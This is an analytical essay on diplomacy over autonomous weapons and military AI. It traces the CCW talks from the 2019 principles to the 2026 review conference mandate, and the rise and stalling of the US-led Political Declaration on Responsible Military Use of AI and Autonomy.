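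Several of the principles restate law. Under them, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states must ensure accountability for developing and using such weapons in accordance with existing international law, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command. The principle on legal review closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but it opens with a reference to states' obligations under international law. Those opening words allow the United States, India and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, to accept the principle without taking on the protocol's duty.

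Under the best-known principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons throughout a weapon's life, from design to use, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use complies with the law. How much interaction this takes depends on the circumstances of the operation and on what the weapon can do. The word "interaction" is deliberately loose, and it covers even an operator who launches a weapon and cannot recall it.

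The word reflects what some governments would not accept. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* attributes most of the difficulties in negotiating the 2019 outcome to Russia and the United States. They objected to references to human control as a critical issue for discussion, and Russia also resisted suggestions that future work might develop parts of a framework for these weapons. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for a ban, but the principles support its account on this point, since they use the phrase "human control" only in the reference to command.

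Two principles set out safeguards. Under one, states acquiring autonomous weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists obtain the weapons. Under the other, risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment. These two principles come closest to asking defence ministries to act, though a ministry that already guards its weapons can easily meet the "should consider" standard.

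The remaining four principles are addressed more to negotiators than to armed forces. Under the first three, negotiators should consider how autonomous technology might help armies comply with the law, should not treat machines as if they were human, and should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The last describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject and as balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Governments that dislike the idea of a treaty have since used this argument to keep the subject out of other forums.

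### The national papers and the 2021 conference

In 2020 the expert group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments to explain in writing how they put the principles into practice. Roughly two dozen answered, or about one party in five. He then summarized what their papers had in common, such as the importance of legal reviews and of keeping people responsible.

This was the closest the CCW came to having states report on what they had done, but the papers mostly described arrangements that already existed. The United States, for example, cited a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, issued seven years before the principles. The papers had no common format, and the group did not make the exercise regular. The pandemic also disrupted its meetings that year.

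At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to move from principles to negotiating a treaty, but others, including India, Russia and the United States, did not. Because the conference decided by consensus, it could not adopt a negotiating mandate and instead extended the expert group's work. According to a 2022 CCW report, the group's new task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could use the existing protocols as examples. This mandate left a treaty possible without requiring the states that opposed one to discuss a draft.

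Some governments then began working in other forums too. In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement in the General Assembly's First Committee on behalf of 70 states, calling for internationally agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for a legally binding instrument. The Caribbean Community adopted a similar declaration that September. These texts were also political declarations, and they had some follow-through, since Austria and a group of like-minded states took the subject to a General Assembly vote that autumn.

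### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding and none has yet opened negotiations, but the votes on them show which governments object.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
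| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Small differences between these totals mean little. The First Committee votes some weeks before the full Assembly, and attendance varies. In 2023 the same resolution received 164 votes in committee and 152 in the Assembly.

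The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the one in 2025, while Israel went from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift to several likely causes, including the change of US administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording. The wording on negotiations did become more pointed. In 2025 the Assembly called on CCW members to complete their work on an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 2026 the First Committee called on them to proceed to negotiations. But the United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI in general, so wording alone is unlikely to explain its change of vote.

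The first resolution led to the secretary-general's 2024 request for views. Seventy-three states replied, a little over a third of UN members and about three times the number that had answered Kārkliņš. That count overstates how much states reported about their own practice, since the request was for opinions about the problem and what to do next, and a state could reply at length without describing any rule its own forces follow. Some did disclose policy. Japan wrote that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at all, 日本時事新聞 reports. It also wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. An outsider could, at least in principle, hold the Japanese government to the first of those statements. A common questionnaire would have produced more statements of that kind.

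The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, the first mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. According to Bruun and colleagues, 96 states took part. They discussed subjects that the CCW, a treaty about armed conflict, mostly leaves out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that armed groups will acquire them. Most governments still regarded the CCW as the best forum for the time being. The 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges but did not order another meeting.

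### The rolling text

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, which allowed governments with opposite aims to edit the same document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the mandate's wording a "carefully crafted formula" when he briefed the General Assembly, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

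In den Bosch introduced that document, the rolling text, in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. Its five parts covered what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how humanitarian law applies, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Delegates went through it paragraph by paragraph and put square brackets around disputed words. According to a note at the head of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", so a government that had agreed to a paragraph for two years could still withdraw its agreement in the last week.

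States disagreed even over the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the group's title. Most states wanted to delete it, because death is a result of how a weapon is used rather than a property of the weapon, and because an instrument limited to lethal weapons might leave out those that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Others, including New Zealand and the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the scope too far. During the September 2025 session Austria warned that a poor definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage the discussion for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

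Many governments favoured a two-tier structure for the rules. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and the second would put limits and requirements on all the others. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful, so the first tier would add something only if it named particular weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role in developing the law of war, wants it to name autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. Much of the argument about the two tiers is about whether to include such a list.

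The second tier depends on what it requires people to do. In den Bosch's draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". This combined the "control" that some states had long demanded with the "judgment" that others preferred, and "context-appropriate" let the amount of each vary. For example, a weapon that shoots down missiles over an empty sea may need less supervision than one that searches for vehicles to attack in a town. Most states endorsed the phrase in 2025, though India and Israel had reservations about whether it would apply at every stage of design, deployment and use.

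States and the ICRC disagreed about whether humanitarian law already requires human control and judgment over autonomous weapons. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that it does, even though no treaty says so explicitly. The United States held that human control and judgment are useful ways of complying with the law but not legal requirements themselves.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to search a district for tanks for six hours, with no means of stopping it, and it destroys three tanks without harming any civilians. On the Austrian view, the commander may have broken the law by giving up control. On the US view, the attack would be lawful if it met the usual tests of distinction, proportionality and precaution. If the law already requires such control, a protocol would write down a duty that binds every state. Otherwise it would create a new duty, and only for the states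 that joined.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

Support for moving to negotiations grew while the drafting continued. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties that regarded the rolling text as a sufficient basis for negotiating. A Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026) reported that more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had taken that position by August 2026. The 66 are just over half of the CCW's parties. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that Belgium warned delegates against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs as the deadline approached.

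The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch told a preparatory committee the following week that it was "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria welcomed the report but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The ICRC later pointed out that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the final text.

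The agreed elements, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, with potentially deadly results. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment of attack. The definition therefore excludes a missile fired at a chosen ship but covers a munition that circles until it finds a radar. The elements retain the word "identify", as India, Japan and Singapore had wanted.

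To comply with humanitarian law, states are to operate the weapons under responsible human command and control. They are to set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and geographical area of an operation, and to make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon. They should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models. A defence official could turn some of these measures into a checklist, which was impossible with the 2019 principles. For example, an order that sends a weapon out with no limit on time or area would fall short. But "suitable" and "where feasible" still leave the details to each government.

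In den Bosch said the outcome on human involvement requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The United States can read this as a way to help states comply, and Austria can read it as something the law demands, so the group seems to have found wording that accommodates the disagreement without resolving it.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The group's report recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group would do next. Governments proposed very different plans for the next stage.

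In October a cross-regional group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a draft mandate with a slower timetable, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States supported a non-binding text in a working paper submitted on 4 November. The table compares these plans with the mandate that the conference adopted.

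| | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

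The US paper argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratifications. It added that well-designed autonomy can reduce danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The claim about speed deserves some scepticism, because states could also have applied the 2019 principles at once, yet a year later only about one party in five had described in writing how it was doing so. Some of the others may have applied them without reporting it, but being able to apply a text immediately is of little use if nobody can tell whether states have done so.

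Procedure took up much of the week. Before the conference opened, diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, particularly the European Union (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia did so on Monday 16 November, disrupting the opening day (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the substantive drafting took place in private.

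Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

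During the night, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, with binding and non-binding provisions, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

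Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and because the sessions were closed, there is no public record to check each step against. The final document does not name the states that objected. But the sequence fits Russia's statement to the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Delegates also heard that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any negotiations.

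The final document mandates the expert group to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that specifies how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. 日本時事新聞, working from the adopted version, reports that the group is to consider whether states need to codify or develop the law further. The group's report must make a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also formally endorsed the elements agreed in September.

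The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, at an estimated cost of 348,700 dollars. Its chair will report progress to the annual meeting of the parties on 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting. The conference also agreed to add one full-time post to the small office that supports the convention. These arrangements make the CCW's work much harder to abandon quietly than the drone declaration's promised second stage, which had no dates, budget or staff.

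The main question, whether the rules will be binding, is still open, as is what they will prohibit, if anything. The parties failed to agree on the preamble of their final declaration or to formally review how the convention and its protocols were operating, which is the purpose of a review conference.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Compared with the 2023 mandate, the new one is a modest advance. The group is now to work on the instrument itself rather than elements of one, has two years instead of three, and must address the legal form before finishing. But it has to make its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or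 the United States can block it from recommending a protocol in 2028 as easily as they blocked a mandate to negotiate one in 2026.

### Whether the principles advanced or delayed a treaty

The 2019 principles arguably supplied the language of a future instrument. The sentence about not transferring responsibility to machines appears almost unchanged in the 2026 elements, as does operation within a chain of human command. The call for risk assessment throughout a weapon's life developed into measures against biased data and overreliance on machines. The principle added in 2019 introduced the idea that human involvement should vary with circumstances, which became "context-appropriate" in the 2026 elements. Anyone drafting a protocol in 2027 can start from paragraphs that Russia, China and the United States have all accepted, and under the CCW's rules a protocol needs the agreement of all three.

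Those governments, however, mostly accepted what they thought the law already was. A week after joining the consensus on the elements, Russia declared its position on regulation unchanged, so it is unlikely to have believed that it had agreed to new limits. In the terms that Downs and his colleagues used for treaties, the elements are shallow, at least for Russia. The more demanding parts, such as the ability to stop a weapon and limits on area and duration, owe more to the work on the rolling text and do not come from the 2019 principles.

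The other reading is that the principles postponed a treaty by giving governments something to refine instead. Twelve years passed between the first expert meeting and the mandate to elaborate an instrument, and at each review conference the opponents of a treaty agreed to just enough further work to keep all sides in the talks. The principle that describes the CCW as an appropriate forum helped them. Russia told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. Bruun and colleagues noticed that the expert group's three-year mandate also made supporters of a treaty cautious about acting in the General Assembly while they waited to see what the Geneva talks would produce.

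The principles probably did little to cause this. The states that opposed a treaty in 2021 and 2026 would have opposed it without them, and the consensus rule would have given them the same veto. The CCW process may, however, have delayed a treaty written elsewhere by the states that want one. The campaign against anti-personnel mines took that route, and states signed a treaty about fourteen months after Canada called for one in October 1996.

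Opinions differ on whether such a treaty would be worth having. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea or the United States would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Supporters of a treaty answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among states that never join, as they believe happened with mines. That argument is weaker for autonomous weapons. An army can do without mines fairly easily, but many armies expect autonomy to be central to how they fight, and outsiders can't see whether a drone chose its own target.

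Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could do so in the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. But the caution that Bruun and colleagues described will probably return. Many of the 163 governments that voted in October for moving to negotiations also prefer to work with the major powers in Geneva, and the drafting mandate, which runs to 2028, gives them a reason to wait.

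## The US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The Geneva talks deal only with weapons that select their own targets. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the US State Department announced a broader declaration covering any military use of AI. Steene and Jenks take this to include weapons, intelligence analysis, payroll and promotion decisions.

The United States also had a diplomatic motive, since it opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and wanted to offer an alternative. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the US approach, known as "responsible AI", which aims to make military AI easier to develop and use, with guardrails that reduce the risks. In May 2023 the United States and six other states submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons, based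 on existing humanitarian law, to the expert group in Geneva, which did not adopt them.

No other government publicly endorsed the February text. US officials negotiated a revision over the following months. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023, the week of the Bletchley Park summit on civilian AI.

### From twelve statements to ten measures

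The February draft had twelve statements, all of which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November text, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures, lettered A to J. It then lists six things that endorsing states "will" do, such as implementing the measures and continuing discussions. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to negotiation over individual words, but some of those words affect what the text requires.

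| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of all actions critical to decisions on use | Nothing |
| Principles for military AI | States adopt, publish and implement them | Armed forces adopt and implement them |
| Human judgment | Personnel exercise appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
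| Faulty systems | Designers build in the ability to shut them down | States have "appropriate safeguards", with shutdown as an example |
| Exports | Further talks should cover exports of military AI | Nothing |
| Over-trust in machines | Nothing | Training should reduce automation bias |
| Protection of civilians | Nothing beyond obeying the law | States should consider using AI to improve it |

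Removing "publish" matters most for follow-through, because anyone can check whether a government has published a set of principles. The promise of "appropriate information" that replaced it is weaker. Two smaller cuts also loosened the text. The draft asked senior officials to oversee "all" military AI with high-consequence applications, and asked states to ensure that their AI "will only be used" in line with international law. The final version omits "all" and "only".

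The negotiators kept the commitment to continued discussions, which Depp also thought had been abandoned, but moved it to the list of six commitments at the end. They removed the sentence about applying the practices to exports, so a government can follow every measure at home and still sell its systems to a buyer that follows none.

The line on nuclear weapons was the draft's one significant innovation, according to the journal's note. It came from a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. Depp reports that many of the states that joined did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Depp does not name the states, but Austria and Ireland, which both endorsed the final text, had been leading supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons may therefore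 have helped to remove the line, which was a safeguard on their use.

The omission changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy review already contained the commitment. The outcome document of the 2024 Seoul summit also included it, which was China's main reason for not supporting the document, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Mexico brought a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems to the General Assembly in October 2025, no nuclear-armed state supported it.

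### How closely the measures follow earlier US policy

The measures draw on two Pentagon texts in particular. The first is a set of five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020 during Donald Trump's first term, which say the department's systems must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The second is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The department reissued it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department unveiled the draft declaration, and left its core unchanged, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

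Measure B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews". The Pentagon already conducts legal reviews of weapons, and its directive on the law of war also covers training and the reporting of violations, which Steene and Jenks count among the appropriate steps. A sentence on using AI to protect civilians better was added in November, but it only asks states to "consider" doing so.

Measure C, on senior oversight, closely resembles the senior-level reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires, with some exceptions, before formal development of an autonomous weapon and again before fielding. On paper, measure C goes further than the directive because it applies to any military AI with "high-consequence applications". A program that proposes targets to a commander could have such consequences without being an autonomous weapon. But the declaration does not define "high-consequence", so each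 state decides which of its systems need senior attention.

**Bias, care and documentation.** Measures D, E and F correspond to the "equitable", "responsible" and "traceable" principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The negotiators changed the Pentagon's "deliberate steps" on bias to "proactive steps", which Depp takes to mean that states should deal with bias before it appears.

**Training.** Under measure G, people who use or approve military AI must understand it well enough to judge when to rely on it. The 2020 principles already required relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and Directive 3000.09 required training for the operators of autonomous weapons. The main addition in measure G is attention to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

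Measures H and I follow the "reliable" principle almost word for word. Both texts call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses across a system's whole life. The uses must be defined first because testers need to know what a system is for before they can say whether it works. Measure I adds that states should check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow. But the declaration sets no thresholds, so two states could test the same targeting software to very different standards and both follow the measure.

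Measure J calls for safeguards on all military AI, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Both abilities come from the "governable" principle. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic systems that can destroy an off-course space rocket faster than a person could.

That leaves measure A, under which armed forces should adopt and implement the principles. The Pentagon had already done this through a 2021 memorandum and a 2022 strategy, so the United States could endorse its own declaration without writing any new rules. Several allies were in much the same position, since France (2019), Australia (2020) and Britain (2022) had published their own military AI documents, and in 2021 NATO had adopted principles substantially similar to the Pentagon's.

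### Who endorsed it

Counts of endorsing states differ partly because some include the United States and others do not. Harris's 32 states on 1 November 2023 are the 31 that some writers cite plus the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed the United States and 45 others. The total was 47 by 22 November, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and 49 by January 2024, according to Kahn's *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024). It reached 54 at the March plenary and 58 on the State Department's list in late November 2024.

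China is not on the November 2023 list, and Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that it was "notably absent". Some accounts mistakenly name it as an endorsing state, probably because it agreed to a separate and more general text, the Hague summit's call to action, on the day that the United States unveiled its draft. Russia is not on the list either, and Depp noted in March 2024 that India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined.

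The 46 endorsing countries include 29 of NATO's 31 members at the time. The exceptions were Norway and Poland, and Norway had still not joined in March 2024. France and Turkey joined, although neither had endorsed the drone declaration. The 17 countries outside NATO range from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have advanced AI industries, to Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino.

Kahn considered this breadth one of the declaration's two main strengths, along with its coverage of all military uses of AI. Depp was more cautious, writing that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior" and that the United States needed to reach undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The NATO members had already approved similar principles. Malawi and Libya may have had more to change, but they also had less military AI to apply the measures to.

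### The plenary and the working groups

Officials had promised a first meeting in early 2024, and it took place near Washington on 19 and 20 March. Sixty countries attended, of which 46 were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*. Eight endorsing states therefore did not attend.

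Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, including its ethical principles and its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials that it had released the year before. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, presented it and answered questions. The participants then set up three working groups to prepare for a second plenary in 2025.

| Working group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
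| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, documentation, training (E, F, G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal review, senior oversight, bias (B, C, D) |

The groups divided nine of the ten measures between them. None covered measure A, on whether armed forces had adopted the principles at all, so no group was responsible for asking each government what it had done. The groups could instead compare methods, which officials could probably discuss with less embarrassment.

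None of the three groups has published a guideline, a set of test methods or a report. They may have produced drafts for governments only. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the plenary, valued the process because governments could discuss their difficulties with each other in private. Because of that privacy, there is no public list of the groups' meetings, and outsiders cannot tell how far the groups got in the ten months before the US administration changed.

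The March plenary is the only full meeting of endorsing states on record. Supporters also held an event at the UN to present the declaration's "concrete solutions", which UN Web TV describes as expert exchanges, shared best practice and help for states building their capacity.

### The sponsor's change of course

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the second plenary did not take place. According to Just Security, the process "stopped" with the change of administration. The drone declaration's drafting group, by contrast, had continued for almost two years after a change of US president.

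The administration has not explained the decision, but its other policies make its reasons fairly clear. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulation, as Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*. That October, the US voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, which it had supported a year earlier. Explaining the vote, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would place a critical technology and American forces under central control, and called deciding the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty.

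These objections do not really apply to the US-led declaration. American officials wrote it, it is not binding, and it has no UN body behind it. A government that disliked the UN process could have kept the declaration as an alternative, which is roughly the role the State Department had intended for it. Even so, the administration seems to have placed little value on it.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 points to a second reason. One section, meant to clarify "responsible AI", is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found no mention of ethical use in the six-page document, which treats responsible AI as one of the obstacles to faster adoption. The strategy launched seven projects, including one to use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying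 out strikes, and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

Under that clause a supplier can't restrict the Pentagon's legal uses of its model. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. "Any lawful use" is compatible with measure B, which is about obeying the law. But the other measures call for testing, training and oversight whether or not the law requires them, and the new contract language doesn't ensure any of these.

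The strategy did not rescind Directive 3000.09, the earlier policy on human control of weapons. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, which ended on 3 September, to update the directive, and requires him to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the update should tighten the directive's definitions, because people often confuse different kinds of autonomous weapon.

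The June memorandum overlaps with the declaration more than the January strategy does. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders agencies to test them and train staff, and holds commanders accountable at every level. Those provisions resemble measures G, I and J. However, it addresses "ideological bias" rather than the unintended bias covered by measure D. It refers to applicable laws but does not mention international humanitarian law, the declaration or the endorsing states. It mentions allies only as partners in dealing with threats from foreign AI.

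On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A Pentagon memo two months later set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The declaration does not discourage any of this. But Directive 3000.09, the main US rule behind the declaration's measure on senior oversight, is being revised while the Pentagon prepares to field many more autonomous systems.

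### Whether the United States has withdrawn

The United States appears to have stopped convening the endorsing states without withdrawing its own endorsement. It has announced no withdrawal, and Just Security's account of February 2026, which describes the process as discontinued, does not mention one. In April 2026 Grantland and colleagues still cited the State Department's web page for the text. This is weak evidence by itself, but the administration publicly left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and it would have had little reason to hide leaving a declaration.

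The text contains no procedure for leaving, and the United States could remain an endorsing state indefinitely without acting on it. It has dropped one of the six commitments, to pursue discussions among the endorsing states, at least as their host. Its vote at the UN is hard to reconcile with the promise to engage the rest of the world in other forums. It still carries out some of the measures, but mostly because they were US policy anyway.

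Other governments could have kept the meetings going. The declaration does not name a host or reserve any role for the United States, and the leaders of the working groups included Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal. None of them has publicly tried to call a second plenary. They may have seen little point without the country that supplied most of the technical material, or preferred to focus on the summits and the UN, where meetings on the same subject were continuing.

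### What the declaration added

The exchanges arguably helped smaller armed forces, because few defence ministries have the staff to work out for themselves how to test a learning system or document its training data. Before 2023 the Pentagon shared such knowledge mainly through its AI Partnership for Defense, which had 16 member countries. Kahn thought the United States had missed an opportunity by not pressing others sooner to adopt policies like Directive 3000.09. The declaration extended the sharing of knowledge to more than 50 governments. Ministries that attended the plenary could get a free toolkit and the name of the person who wrote it.

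The exchange could also go the other way. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, pointed to Ukraine's experience of using AI and autonomy in war. She said the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, "not just a piece of paper".

All of this is plausible, but the testimony comes from the hosts. Johnson reported "incredibly positive feedback" from allies, and Stewart praised the presentation. No smaller military has publicly described introducing a test or training course because of the plenary or a working group. Officials could also have found the toolkit online without endorsing anything. The plenary gave them two days of discussion, and the working groups meant to turn this into regular help had less than a year to do so.

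Kahn also argued for the declaration as a confidence-building measure, like those Cold War rivals used to avoid misreading each other. An AI system that works in tests may fail in the field, and an opponent might mistake the failure for an attack. Proper testing makes such accidents less likely, even if the opponent has not endorsed the declaration. But the Cold War measures worked largely because both sides took part, and China and Russia did not join the declaration.

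The opposing argument is that the text only recorded what the United States already did. Depp, who supported the declaration, wrote that the first draft "essentially restated" principles from US policy documents. The measures do match the 2020 principles, and the one clear addition, on nuclear weapons, was dropped during the negotiations. Downs and his colleagues would call the declaration shallow for the United States and most of NATO, though it may have been deeper for some of the other endorsing states.

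The declaration recorded US policy rather than US practice. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons with target recognition, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Even a declaration that only made the Pentagon follow its existing rules would therefore have changed US practice.

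Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a change. Days before Harris announced the endorsing states, DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the Pentagon would not discuss how its review process applied to any particular weapon. The United States later promised to release "appropriate information" about how it was implementing the measures, but in June 2026 the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" about the directive's use, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

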